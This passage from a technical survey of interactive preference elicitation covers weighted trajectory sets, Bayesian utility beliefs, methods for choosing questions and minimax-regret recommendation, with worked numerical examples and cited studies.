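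A full policy is also hard to judge. Shao and colleagues ask how anyone could use a long list of states and actions, such as "turning left", to tell whether a car is safe. Comparing single actions doesn't work either, because one step of a route means little by itself. A natural alternative is to show the user a trajectory, which is the record of one complete run, such as a single drive to the airport.

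Comparing single trajectories can be misleading, however. Shao and colleagues imagine one policy that produces good or bad trajectories at random and another that always produces mediocre ones. Suppose a good trajectory is worth 10 to the user, a bad one 0 and a mediocre one 6. If 55% of the first policy's trajectories are good, the user will prefer its trajectory in 55% of comparisons. But its average value is 5.5, so the user would be better off with the mediocre policy.

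The error is treating a judgment about two trajectories as a judgment about two policies. The system can still use the answer to learn the weights if it knows what each trajectory returned. If a user with linear utility prefers a trajectory that returned (5, 9) to one that returned (8, 3), then w, the weight on the first objective, is less than 2/3, whichever policies produced the trajectories.

For comparing the policies themselves, Shao and colleagues propose a weighted trajectory set. This is a short list of trajectories τᵢ with probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1, such that

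Σᵢ pᵢ Φ(τᵢ) = V^π,

where Φ(τᵢ) is the total reward vector of trajectory τᵢ. Every trajectory must be one that the policy could really produce. Their example is a choice between driving to the airport, which takes 40 minutes with probability 0.9 and three hours with probability 0.1, and a subway ride that always takes an hour. Driving averages 54 minutes, but the user can also see the risk.

With k objectives, the list never needs more than k + 1 trajectories, because any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them (Carathéodory's theorem). Suppose B produces four trajectories with equal probability, worth (10, 2), (2, 10), (8, 8) and (4, 4). Their average is (6, 6). The first two add up to (12, 12), and so do the last two, so the system can move probability from one pair to the other without changing the average. Moving all of it to the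 last pair leaves (8, 8) and (4, 4), each with probability 1/2.

A real policy may have far too many possible trajectories to list, as their number can grow exponentially with the length of a run. Shao and colleagues therefore build the set one step at a time. They begin with the possible first steps and give each the value

J(τ) = reward so far + expected reward from here to the end.

They reduce these to at most k + 1, extend each by one step, reduce again, and continue to the end of the run. The weighted average of the J values equals V^π at every step, so the final set represents V^π exactly. The method also keeps the guarantee on the number of questions that Shao and colleagues prove for direct comparisons of policies.

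Running the policy many times and showing the user a sample of the results is easier, but it can miss rare events. Suppose one car crashes once in 1,000 trips and another once in 10,000. A sample of 100 trips with the more dangerous car has about a 90% chance of containing no crash, so the two cars would usually look equally safe. If the safety objective counts crashes, a weighted set for the more dangerous car must include a crash with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or the average would be wrong.

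Trajectories with the exact average can still give the user an inaccurate impression of a policy. In the example above, the system could instead have kept (10, 2) and (2, 10), which also average (6, 6). This set suggests that each run favours one objective over the other, while the original set suggests that runs are good or bad overall. A user with linear utility should treat the two sets as equal, but someone who worries about bad days might not. The sets also grow with the number of objectives. With 11 objectives, as in Amsterdam, comparing two policies could involve 24 trajectories.

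### Adjusting bounds

Experts often think in terms of targets and limits. In brachytherapy, which treats cancer with a radiation source inside the body, a clinician may want more than 95% of a tumour covered and refuse to go below 90%. The clinician may also want the bladder to receive less than 513 centigrays and never more than 601. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) calls the targets soft bounds and the limits hard bounds. The paper's system, Active-MoSH, shows the user a few Pareto-optimal solutions, and the user responds by moving one bound.

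Asking the user for a bound resembles Wierzbicki's reference points, but the system also uses the answer to estimate the user's preferences. It treats the stated bound as a noisy reading of the bound the user really wants. It also assumes that the user is now most interested in solutions near the new bound, so it ranks the displayed solutions by their distance from that bound and updates its belief about the user's weights as if the user had given the ranking. That assumption is strong, because people may also move a slider just to see what happens. A separate component slightly relaxes a hard bound to check whether the user is missing a much better solution just beyond it.

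Chen and colleagues asked 21 Mechanical Turk workers to choose AI-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. After two rounds, adjusting bounds had led to better options than pairwise comparison or full ranking (adjusted p = 0.05 for both). Its lead over partial ranking, in which people order only the top three, was not significant. The workers rated each format from 1 to 5:

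| Format | Mental effort | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting bounds | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Partial ranking | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 2.58 |

Full ranking took the least effort here, whereas Zintgraf's participants found it slightly more effort than pairwise comparison. The effort of ranking probably depends on the interface and the length of the list.

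The largest difference appeared in a case study with one expert, who planned treatments for three past brachytherapy patients with a limit of 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues scored the plans on six objectives relative to the plan that clinicians had approved, with 1 meaning equally good. The expert averaged 1.11 by adjusting bounds, 0.82 by full ranking, and 0.80 by partial ranking and by pairwise comparison. For one patient, the expert found a plan with 96.0% coverage and 436.2 centigrays to the bladder, better than the approved plan's 95.6% and 457.8. With pairwise comparison, the expert struggled to find a plan better than 89.0% and 556.3.

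These results are encouraging for experts who already know their limits, but they come from one person and three cases. The magazine study's measure of success also somewhat favours the new format, because it uses a utility function defined by soft and hard bounds.

### One answer per objective

Sometimes no instrument measures an objective. For example, only the wearer of a robotic exoskeleton can judge whether its gait is comfortable, while a technician may care about saving energy. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Astudillo, Li and colleagues (2024) ask which of several designs is best on each objective separately, so the wearer and the technician don't have to agree on an overall winner.

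Dueling scalarized Thompson sampling keeps a separate model of each objective. In each round, it draws random weights for the objectives. For each design in the next query, it then draws a random guess at the objectives that is consistent with the answers so far, and picks the design that would be best under that guess, judging mainly by the lowest weighted objective. Changing the weights every round moves the search along the whole Pareto front.

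The researchers tested their method on six simulated problems, including driving and exoskeleton design, with 100 queries after an initial random set. They measured how much of the space of outcomes was dominated by the designs each method found. Theirs was best or tied for best on five problems and second on the other. It also consistently beat a method that asked for one overall preference, though the researchers had assumed that such overall answers would be inconsistent. They prove that, with finitely many designs, a slightly modified version eventually identifies the whole Pareto front.

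This format does not reveal how the user weighs the objectives. Every user would answer that A is better on the first objective and B on the second, whatever weights they use. The answers show which trade-offs are available, but someone still has to choose between them, perhaps by answering an overall comparison at the end.

### Free text

A pairwise answer contains at most one bit of information, and it doesn't explain why the user prefers one option. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) instead show the user one robot trajectory and ask how to improve it. If the user says "move farther from the stove", the system infers that they would prefer a similar trajectory farther from the stove. It also infers that this distance matters more to them at this point than speed or anything else they could have mentioned.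 The system first has to learn what such phrases mean from pairs of trajectories with descriptions of how they differ. In a study with people and a real robot, this approach earned a 23.9% higher subjective score than pairwise comparison and was 11.3% more time-efficient.

Large language models let users give much less restricted answers. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a language model asks the user questions, reads the replies and labels up to 64 pairs of observed outcomes per round with the user's likely preference. A Gaussian process learns from these labels, and a standard query selection rule chooses what to try next. Labelling pairs worked better than having the language model score each outcome, so comparisons seem to suit both people and the language model.

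Across ten test environments, one message per round could outperform 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, or even as many exact utility scores. This is possible because a score describes one outcome, while a sentence such as "accuracy matters most, but training must finish overnight" applies to all of them. The advantage was largest in the first rounds, and the other formats caught up as answers accumulated.

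These numbers probably overstate what people would achieve. The user was another language model, which had a written description of the true utility function. A real user may not know their preferences well enough to describe them. Kobalczyk and colleagues call for studies with people.

Errors can also arise when a system translates a user's requests into settings for a solver. Ceyhan tested ParetoChat, which translates requests into weights, priorities or reference points, also with a language model as the user. That user inspected five to seven solutions on average, compared with 9 to 25 for reference points and NIMBUS, but its final choice was worse on average when the utility function was nonlinear. In a case study on assigning couriers to orders, ParetoChat turned "Now minimize delivery delay" into a strict priority, but turned "Now minimize pickup duration", a request of the same form,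 into a weight of 1.0 with 0.1 on each of the other objectives. Showing users the translated settings would let them correct such inconsistencies.

### When to use each format

Pairwise comparison is a sensible default when each option takes time to inspect, as a video does, or when the user is new to the problem. It also suits the final stage, when the system has one question left to settle, such as whether w is above or below 0.6. Ranking is better when the user can see a handful of options side by side and wants to keep track of earlier ones. If only the best option matters, the user can pick it without ranking the rest.

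Coarse ratings are useful for sorting a large pool when the system has no value vectors to generalise from. Precise scores make sense only if the user already understands the scale, such as amounts of money. Grouping works best when software can arrange many similar behaviours beforehand.

Adjusting bounds suits experts who know their real limits and will use the system often enough to justify the extra effort. Separate answers for each objective work well when the objectives are a matter of judgment, especially if different people judge them. Free text is most useful at the start, when one sentence can rule out large parts of the search. The system could then switch to comparisons, which are harder to misinterpret.

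Comparing value vectors is usually enough if the outcomes are predictable and the units are familiar to the user. If outcomes vary a lot between runs, the user should see several trajectories with their probabilities, including the rare bad ones.

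## How can the system represent its uncertainty about the user's utility?

Most of the inferences so far have treated an answer as certain. If a user with w = 0.55 picks A by mistake, the system then concludes that w > 0.6 and permanently rules out B. To tolerate such mistakes, the system can instead keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions, and update it after each answer.

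### Updating a belief

Let b(w) be the probability the system gives to weight w before a question. The likelihood P(a | w) is the probability that a user with weight w would give answer a. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

b′(w) = b(w) P(a | w) / Σ b(v) P(a | v),

where the sum runs over all the weights v that the system considers possible. The numerator is the probability that the user has weight w and gives answer a. The denominator is the total probability of the answer, and dividing by it makes the new belief add up to 1.

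Suppose the system considers five weights equally likely and assumes that users answer wrongly 10% of the time. The user says they prefer B to A. This answer is correct if the weight is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, so the numerator for each of these weights is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. It is wrong if the weight is 0.7 or 0.9, so the numerator for each of these is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Dividing by the total, 0.58, gives a probability of about 0.31 for each of the first three weights and 0.034 for each of the other two. The user then says they prefer B to C, and the system repeats the calculation.

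| w | Best policy | Initial belief | After "B over A" | After "B over C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | C | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | C | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | A | 0.20 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.20 | 0.034 | 0.08 |

The system chooses a policy by comparing expected utilities, which depend only on the average weight when utility is linear. After the first answer the average is 0.33, so C has an expected utility of 6.7, higher than B's, even though the user has just said they like B. After the second answer the average is 0.5, and B has the highest expected utility, at 6 compared with 5 for A and C. No weight has been ruled out, so further answers could still correct a mistake.

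### How likely is a wrong answer?

The simplest likelihood assumes that the user answers wrongly at a constant rate. Reymond and colleagues set this rate to 5%, and at 0% the method reduces to cutting the weight space. A constant rate makes mistakes equally likely on easy and hard questions, but people presumably make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good.

The logistic likelihood, also called the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability depend on the difference in utility:

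P(B over A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(B) − u(A))/λ)).

This is the two-option case of the Plackett-Luce model for rankings. The noise level λ controls how often the user makes mistakes. Answers become perfectly reliable as λ approaches 0 and nearly random when λ is very large.

The probit likelihood starts from a story about the user. The user perceives each option's utility with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and picks whichever option seems better. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so

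P(B over A | w) = Φ((u(B) − u(A)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Starting again from equal beliefs, the answer "B over A" leads to these results:

| w | u(B) − u(A) | Constant error, 10% | Logistic, λ = 1 | Probit, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 0.034 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
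| 0.9 | −3 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

Under the logistic and probit models, 0.7 is now more plausible than 0.9, because wrongly choosing B would reduce the first user's utility by 1 and the second user's by 3. The models differ mainly in the probability they assign to large mistakes. A mistake that loses 3 units of utility has a 4.7% chance in the logistic model and a 1.7% chance in the probit model. In both, the noise level has to match the scale of the utilities. If all the utilities were multiplied by ten and λ stayed at 1, the system would treat nearly every answer as certain.

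All three models also assume that a user's mistakes are independent, so answers that repeat the same misunderstanding count as strong evidence about the user's utility. A later section covers users who break these assumptions.

### Bayesian logistic regression

With linear utility and the logistic likelihood, each answer becomes a data point for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The input is the difference between the two value vectors, which for B and A is x = (−4, 6). The unknown is θ = w/λ, which has one entry per objective. The probability of the answer is 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x)). The direction of θ gives the trade-off between objectives, and its length shows how consistent the answers are.

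Ordinary logistic regression finds the θ that makes the answers most probable. This fails after one answer, because the probability of "B over A" keeps rising as the second entry of θ grows, so the best estimate is infinite. That estimate would imply that only the second objective matters, with no uncertainty left for further questions to reduce. The Bayesian version avoids this by starting from a normal distribution over θ, which makes extreme values unlikely.

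The resulting belief is no longer exactly normal. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* presents the Laplace approximation as a way to make logistic models tractable. It replaces the belief with a normal distribution centred on the belief's peak, with a spread determined by the curvature there. Each answer adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the inverse of the covariance matrix, where p is the predicted probability of the answer at the peak. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the system gave the answer a 50% probability and 0.09 when it gave 90%, so predictable answers narrow the belief much less.

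This belief is compact. With six objectives, it consists of 27 numbers, 6 for the centre and 21 for the covariance. However, it has only one peak, and it gives some probability to negative weights, which would mean that the user prefers less of an objective. It also assumes linear utility, so it cannot represent the user who requires at least 7 on the second objective. When that user picks D, worth (4, 7), over B and C, the system treats the choice as noise, and more answers will make it more confident in some weight for which D is not the best policy.

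### Particle filters

A particle filter represents the belief as a list of candidate weight vectors, called particles, each with its own probability. The five weights in the tables are a very small example. After each answer, the system multiplies each particle's probability by the likelihood of that answer given the particle's weights, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Reymond and colleagues used 100 evenly spaced particles for bandits with two objectives.

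Representing the belief with particles requires few assumptions. The belief can have any shape, including one with two separate peaks, and the method works with any likelihood. Each particle can hold linear weights or the parameters of some other utility function.

The drawback is that the number of particles grows exponentially with the number of objectives. An even grid in steps of 0.01 has 101 points for two objectives, 5,151 for three, 176,851 for four and about 97 million for six. A coarser grid can leave no particle near the user's true weights. If no particle lies between 0.4 and 0.6, every particle contradicts either "B over A" or "B over C", and the system has to assume that a consistent user made a mistake. Reymond and colleagues suggest replacing implausible particles with new ones in more promising regions. This uses the particles better, but the first few answers then determine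 where the system looks, and they may be wrong.

### Gaussian processes

Logistic regression and particle filters both need a formula for the utility function. A Gaussian process, which Zintgraf and colleagues used to compare question formats, does not. It treats the utilities of any set of value vectors as jointly normal random variables, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly the utilities of two vectors are related. Roijers and colleagues use

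k(V, V′) = exp(−‖V − V′‖² / (2φ)),

where ‖V − V′‖ is the distance between the vectors and φ controls how quickly the relation fades. With φ = 10, the utilities of B and D have a correlation of exp(−5/20), or 0.78, while those of B and A have one of exp(−52/20), or 0.07. If the user turns out to like B, the system also raises its estimate for D but hardly changes its estimate for A. This kernel assumes that utility changes smoothly, so it can represent a strict minimum of 7 only as a steep slope.

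Because the user chooses between options instead of reporting their utility, the system again has to approximate the posterior, which is its belief about the user's utility after seeing the answers. Zintgraf and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization* (Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo, 2025) uses variational inference, which picks the closest match to the posterior from a family of simpler distributions. The computation typically grows with the cube of the number of data points, which is manageable for a few dozen questions.

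The number of questions is a bigger problem. What the system learns about one value vector applies mainly to nearby vectors, and each added objective enlarges the space to cover. When Roijers and colleagues went from two objectives to four and six, their system fell further behind one that knew the true utility function. It also became unstable when noise in the user's judgments reached about 20% of the best arm's utility. Huber and colleagues found good solutions with up to nine objectives, but their simulated users answered 50 questions after 12 to 30 initial random ones.

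A Gaussian process also doesn't require utility to increase with each objective. Before the user answers any questions, a process with the same mean everywhere gives a 50% chance that the user prefers (5, 5) to (6, 6). Answers reduce such errors but do not rule them out, and Huber and colleagues note that functions drawn from a Gaussian process are almost never increasing everywhere. Roijers and colleagues therefore remove dominated arms in a separate step, so the system neither pulls them nor asks about them. Huber and colleagues instead add 64 artificial comparisons in which a dominating vector beats a dominated one, which gave a modest improvement.

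A third option is to use a utility function that can only increase as each objective improves. In *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016) multiply one rising curve per objective. Each curve has two parameters and can be almost straight or almost a step, so it can represent a minimum requirement. Users can answer that they have no preference. The researchers measured how well the learned function ranked 10,000 test vectors, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Scores were 0.85 to 0.96 for linear utility with two objectives, but only 0.65 to 0.69 with one strict requirement and about 0.3 with two. Requirements may therefore be hard to learn from comparisons even when the function can represent them.

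### Users with more than one set of preferences

The same person may put cost first on some days and safety first on others. Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, model such a user, or a group of different users, as a mixture of preference types. Type k has its own weight vector wₖ and accounts for a share ηₖ of the answers, so the likelihood becomes

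P(V over V′) = Σₖ ηₖ Φ((u(V; wₖ) − u(V′; wₖ)) / (√2 σ)).

The system learns the shares and the weights together. It doesn't need the exact number of types, because its Dirichlet process prior shrinks the shares of types that the answers don't support.

The researchers compared this with other methods on two standard benchmarks and on 10,000 simulated designs for a plastics plant, with return on investment and six environmental measures as objectives. They report a final regret of 0.282, against 0.697 for the method in *Multiobjective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki and colleagues, 2024), which assumes a single utility function. In the plant example, the estimated shares of the three types settled after about 20 rounds near the true values of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, though the method slightly underestimated the smallest. The single-utility method did better when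 the simulated user had only one type.

These results come from five runs per method, with simulated users built from the same kind of types the model assumes. The system also maximizes average utility across types, which can produce a compromise that suits none of them. Suppose a user with linear utility has w = 0.9 half the time and w = 0.1 otherwise. The average utility is 5 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so the system picks B. But at any given time, either A or C is worth 9 to the user, who would prefer it to B. If the system can switch policies, it should find out which type currently applies.

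### Choosing questions for information

A belief also helps the system to choose its next question. Let p be the probability, averaged over the belief, that the user will pick the first option. An obvious rule is to ask the question with the least predictable answer, measured by its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which has its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5.

Volume removal similarly picks the question that will eliminate the most belief in the worst case. It scores each question by the smaller of the amounts of belief that the two possible answers would eliminate. This score equals 1 − max(p, 1 − p) and is again highest at p = 0.5.

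Both rules have the same flaw. If the two options are identical, the user has to guess, so p = 0.5 and the question gets the highest possible score although the answer is worthless. Information gain corrects this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the user's weight:

information gain = H(p) − E_w[H(P(first option | w))].

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes the first term as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second as the person's own uncertainty. The best questions have answers that are hard for the system to predict but easy for the user to give. A question with two identical options scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In the five-weight example with a 10% error rate, the question "A or B?" has p = 0.42 and scores 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51 bits.

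*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules using simulated users and people. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule about a simulated car or a robot. With information gain, the system learned faster in every case and received fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Dubey and colleagues split information gain into information about which type of user is answering and information about that type's weights. Choosing questions only to identify the type worked quickly at first but then stalled, and a combination of the two did best.

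Choosing questions carefully does not always work better than choosing them at random. Dewancker and colleagues chose pairs whose difference in utility was most uncertain, using its variance as a substitute for entropy. Random questions did about as well overall, and better on three of the four linear utility functions tested.

### Choosing questions for the decision

Information about w is useful only if it can change the choice of policy. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.42, 0.46, 0.54 or 0.64, and the user makes no mistakes. The average is 0.515, so the system would currently choose B.

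| Question | Possible answers | Information gain | Expected utility of the choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? | A 50%, C 50% | 1 bit | 6.0 |
| A or B? | A 25%, B 75% | 0.81 bits | 6.1 |

Asking "A or C?" splits the weights evenly, but B remains the best choice after either answer. Asking "A or B?" gives less information, but a quarter of the time the answer shows that the user has w = 0.64, which makes A worth 6.4 to them.

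The expected value of information measures this benefit directly. For a question q, it is

E_a[max_π E[u(V^π) | a]] − max_π E[u(V^π)],

where a is the answer. The first term is the expected utility of the policy chosen after the answer, and the second is that of the policy the system would choose now. Researchers in Bayesian optimisation call this the knowledge gradient when it looks one step ahead. It is slow to compute because the system has to simulate every answer, update its belief and choose a policy again.

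When answers contain no mistakes, there is a shortcut. Lin and colleagues introduced it for pairs of value vectors in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022), and Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extended it to larger sets. The system asks about the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option,

EUBO(V, V′) = E[max(u(V), u(V′))].

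In the example, this is 6.1 for A and B, and 5.75 for A and C. The shortcut works because the system can replace the most valuable question with a choice between the two policies it would recommend after that question's two possible answers. Asking the user to make this choice is at least as good, since the user will always pick the better policy.

With logistic noise, Astudillo and colleagues prove that the shortcut's question is worth at most 0.28λ less than the best question would be with perfect answers. If λ = 1, this bound is too loose to be useful in the example, where the whole gain at stake is 0.1. But ignoring noise when choosing the question can also help. With a 10% error rate, a single answer in favour of A raises A's expected utility to only 5.98, so the system would still choose B, and the knowledge gradient of "A or B?" is zero. A second answer in favour of A would raise it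 to 6.34, but the knowledge gradient accounts for only the next answer. EUBO still selects "A or B?".

In tests with up to 150 noisy answers, EUBO beat the other rules on all but one problem. One of the other rules maximised information about which option is best, but it relies on a difficult approximation that may have hurt its results. A version of expected improvement did well early but then tended to stall, because it avoids showing the current favourite again. The pairwise format that Zintgraf and colleagues used avoids this problem by always including the previous winner.

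The same formula can produce a final menu for the user. Huber and colleagues select the 4 or 16 solutions that maximize the expected utility of the user's favorite among them, then let the user pick. This helped most after few questions or noisy answers, when a single recommendation was more likely to be wrong.

### An application to private machine learning

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding noise during training, so that the model reveals little about any one of them. More noise means more privacy but less accuracy, and developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) uses the knowledge gradient to help them decide.

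Both the developer's preferences and the accuracy available at each privacy level are uncertain. The system assumes accuracy follows an S-shaped curve and keeps a belief about the curve's parameters. To learn the preferences, it draws a hypothetical curve and asks the developer to pick the best point on it. It computes the likelihood of this choice as it would for the first pick in the Plackett-Luce model. One such choice can reveal more than a comparison of two points.

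The knowledge gradient selects both the curve to show the user and the next privacy level to test. Testing a level requires a search for good training settings. Since the knowledge gradient measures both steps in expected utility, it could also select which step to take next, though the experiments alternated between them. Over 30 runs, the method found the preferred trade-off with less computation and fewer questions than methods based on pairwise comparisons.

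However, the developers were simulated. They chose points according to the model the system assumed, and the researchers drew the developers' weights from the distribution the system used as its initial belief. With real developers, hypothetical curves could also raise the false hopes that Zintgraf and colleagues wanted to avoid.

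## How can a policy be guaranteed good enough when preferences are only partly known?

A policy with the highest expected utility under a belief about a user's preferences can still be a poor choice for that user. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues mention in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006) that this has caused friction with clients of automated purchasing systems. The clients did not want to risk missing savings, even if the odds were low, and they wanted a guaranteed limit on how much they could miss.

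Boutilier and colleagues provide such a limit without using probabilities. Their system keeps every utility function that agrees with the user's answers so far, much like Zionts and Wallenius's method. It then recommends the option with the smallest worst-case loss to the user across these functions.

### Regret in the worst case

With linear utility, let Ω be the set of weights that are still possible. The pairwise maximum regret of a policy π against a rival π′ is the most that the user could lose by getting π instead of π′:

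PMR(π, π′) = max over w in Ω of (w·V^π′ − w·V^π).

The maximum regret of π is its pairwise maximum regret against its strongest rival. Minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any policy achieves:

MR(π) = max over π′ of PMR(π, π′)

MMR = min over π of MR(π)

Suppose w is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Utility is linear in w, so the difference in utility between any two policies is largest at one end of this interval, and the system has to check only the two ends.

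| Policy | Worst loss against A | Against B | Against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B (6, 6) | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| C (0, 10) | 4 | 3 | – | 4 |

The system recommends B, and the user's regret can't exceed 1 for any weight in the interval. If choosing between policies at random is acceptable, following A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise lowers the limit to 2/3. With more than two objectives, a linear program finds the weights that give the highest regret.

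Minimax regret differs from maximin, which chooses the policy with the highest worst-case utility. If w could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, maximin would select B, which is always worth 6, because A might be worth only 4. But B has a maximum regret of 3, since a user with w = 0.9 values A at 9, while A has a maximum regret of 2, at w = 0.4. Minimax regret therefore selects A.

### Asking about the strongest rival

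If a possible loss of 1 is too much, the system needs to ask a question. Wang and Boutilier were among the first to choose questions by their effect on minimax regret. Under one rule from this work, the current solution strategy, the system asks the user to compare the recommended policy (here B) with its strongest rival (A). If the user says "B", then w ≤ 0.6 and B's maximum regret falls to 0. If the user says "A", then w ≥ 0.6 and A's maximum regret is 0. The system can stop asking questions after either answer, although it still doesn't know w. After "B", w could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

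"A or C?" is again a worse question, because the answer "A" would leave B's maximum regret at 1.

The system asks questions until the minimax regret is no higher than a tolerance δ chosen in advance. *Interactive Resolution of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Incremental Elicitation* (Benabbou and Perny, 2018) explains why the regret always reaches this tolerance when the number of options is finite. An answer can only shrink Ω, so no maximum regret can rise. Each question compares two policies, either of which might be better for the user. The answer settles that pair permanently, so the system eventually runs out of unsettled pairs. A higher tolerance reduces the number of questions. With δ = 1, the system in the example could recommend B without asking anything.

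### Unknown rewards in a Markov decision process

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2009, apply this idea to sequential decisions. The user has a reward r(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and the system knows only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. Let f(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy can expect to take action a in state s. The policy's value is then

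Σ f(s, a) r(s, a).

This has the same form as w·V, with the frequencies in place of the value vector and the rewards in place of the weights. But there are many more rewards than weights. For example, ten states and five actions give 50 unknown rewards.

The system asks the user whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint between its bounds. To choose the reward, it multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by how often the recommended policy or its strongest rival uses that reward's state and action, then picks the highest score. For example, a reward with a gap of 10 that comes up 0.1 times scores 1, while one with a gap of 4 that comes up five times scores 20, so the system asks about the second.

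Regan and Boutilier tested this with simulated users on 20 random problems, each with 50 rewards. On average, the system had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and reached zero minimax regret in fewer than 100. Many of the later questions therefore served to prove that the policy was good. A simpler rule, which always halves the largest gap, reduced regret more slowly even though it left less uncertainty about the rewards overall. It shrank the total width of the gaps to 15.6% of the original, compared with 67.8% for the regret-based rule.

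In a second test, the system divided three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. The assumption of exact answers is more plausible here than with people, because the servers would compute them by optimisation and simulation. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) extended the approach to rewards that are sums of separate parts.

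Computing the recommendation is harder than choosing the question. The system can't list every combination of policy and reward function, so it keeps a short list of bad cases and adds to it. In the example with w between 0.4 and 0.7, suppose the list contains only C at w = 0.4. Neither B nor C has any regret there. If the system tries C, it finds a worst case of A at w = 0.7, with a regret of 4, and adds it to the list. B is now the best choice, with a regret of 1, and no case outside the list is worse for B, so the search ends. On product-configuration problems with 30 variables, Boutilier and colleagues needed only 47 cases on average out of about 2.8 × 10¹⁶.

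Finding each worst case in a Markov decision process, however, is a hard optimisation problem. Regan and Boutilier could solve it exactly only for small problems. An approximation took under three seconds per computation on the server problem, and its average error on random problems was well under 10%. But it can underestimate regret, so a system that stops when the approximate regret reaches δ no longer has a strict guarantee.

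### Interactive value iteration

Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), adapt value iteration, a standard algorithm for Markov decision processes with known probabilities, and avoid computing regret. On each pass through the states, value iteration calculates the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, then keeps the best action's value for the next pass. If the rewards have no numerical values, the algorithm may not be able to determine which action is best, so the system asks the user.

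The order of the rewards is known, r₁ < r₂ < … < r_k. The system describes each action by a vector of the expected discounted number of each reward. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes how the system compares two such vectors. It first checks whether one vector has at least as many rewards as the other at or above every level. If neither does, it solves linear programs to check whether the user's earlier answers determine which vector is better, and it asks the user only if they don't.

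Suppose there are three rewards, bad, medium and good, worth 0, m and 1. One action yields a bad and a good reward, and another yields two medium ones. The user prefers the second, so 2m ≥ 1 and m ≥ 0.5. If the system later compares two bad rewards and a good one with three medium ones, it doesn't need to ask the user, because the first option is worth 1 and the second at least 1.5. Comparing one bad and two good rewards with three medium ones requires another question, since 3m could be above or below 2. Real questions would be more awkward, because discounting and chance turn the counts into fractions.

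Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, but the original algorithm asks some questions that turn out not to matter. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* makes three changes. The system waits to ask questions until it has calculated the vectors for all the actions, since a third action may beat both of the two it could not rank. It asks the most informative questions first. In early passes, it accepts small errors, which later passes can correct. The table shows the average number of questions over 20 runs on two simulated tasks: dividing resources between servers, and choosing how strongly to prompt a person with dementia during an activity such as handwashing.

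| Version | Servers | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 189 | 170 |
| With delayed questions | 109 | 115 |
| Also asking the most informative first | 87 | 78 |
| Also accepting small early errors | 66 | 71 |

The server problem is the same size as Regan and Boutilier's, but the 66 questions asked here are not comparable to their 200. Here the user has already ranked the rewards and then compares whole bundles of them, which can take more thought than answering a question about a single reward.

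### Asking during a search

In *Incremental Weight Elicitation for Multiobjective State Space Search*, Benabbou and Perny (2015) look for the best route through a network in which every step is measured on several criteria, such as time, energy and risk. The number of Pareto-optimal routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so finding them all before asking the user any questions may take too long.

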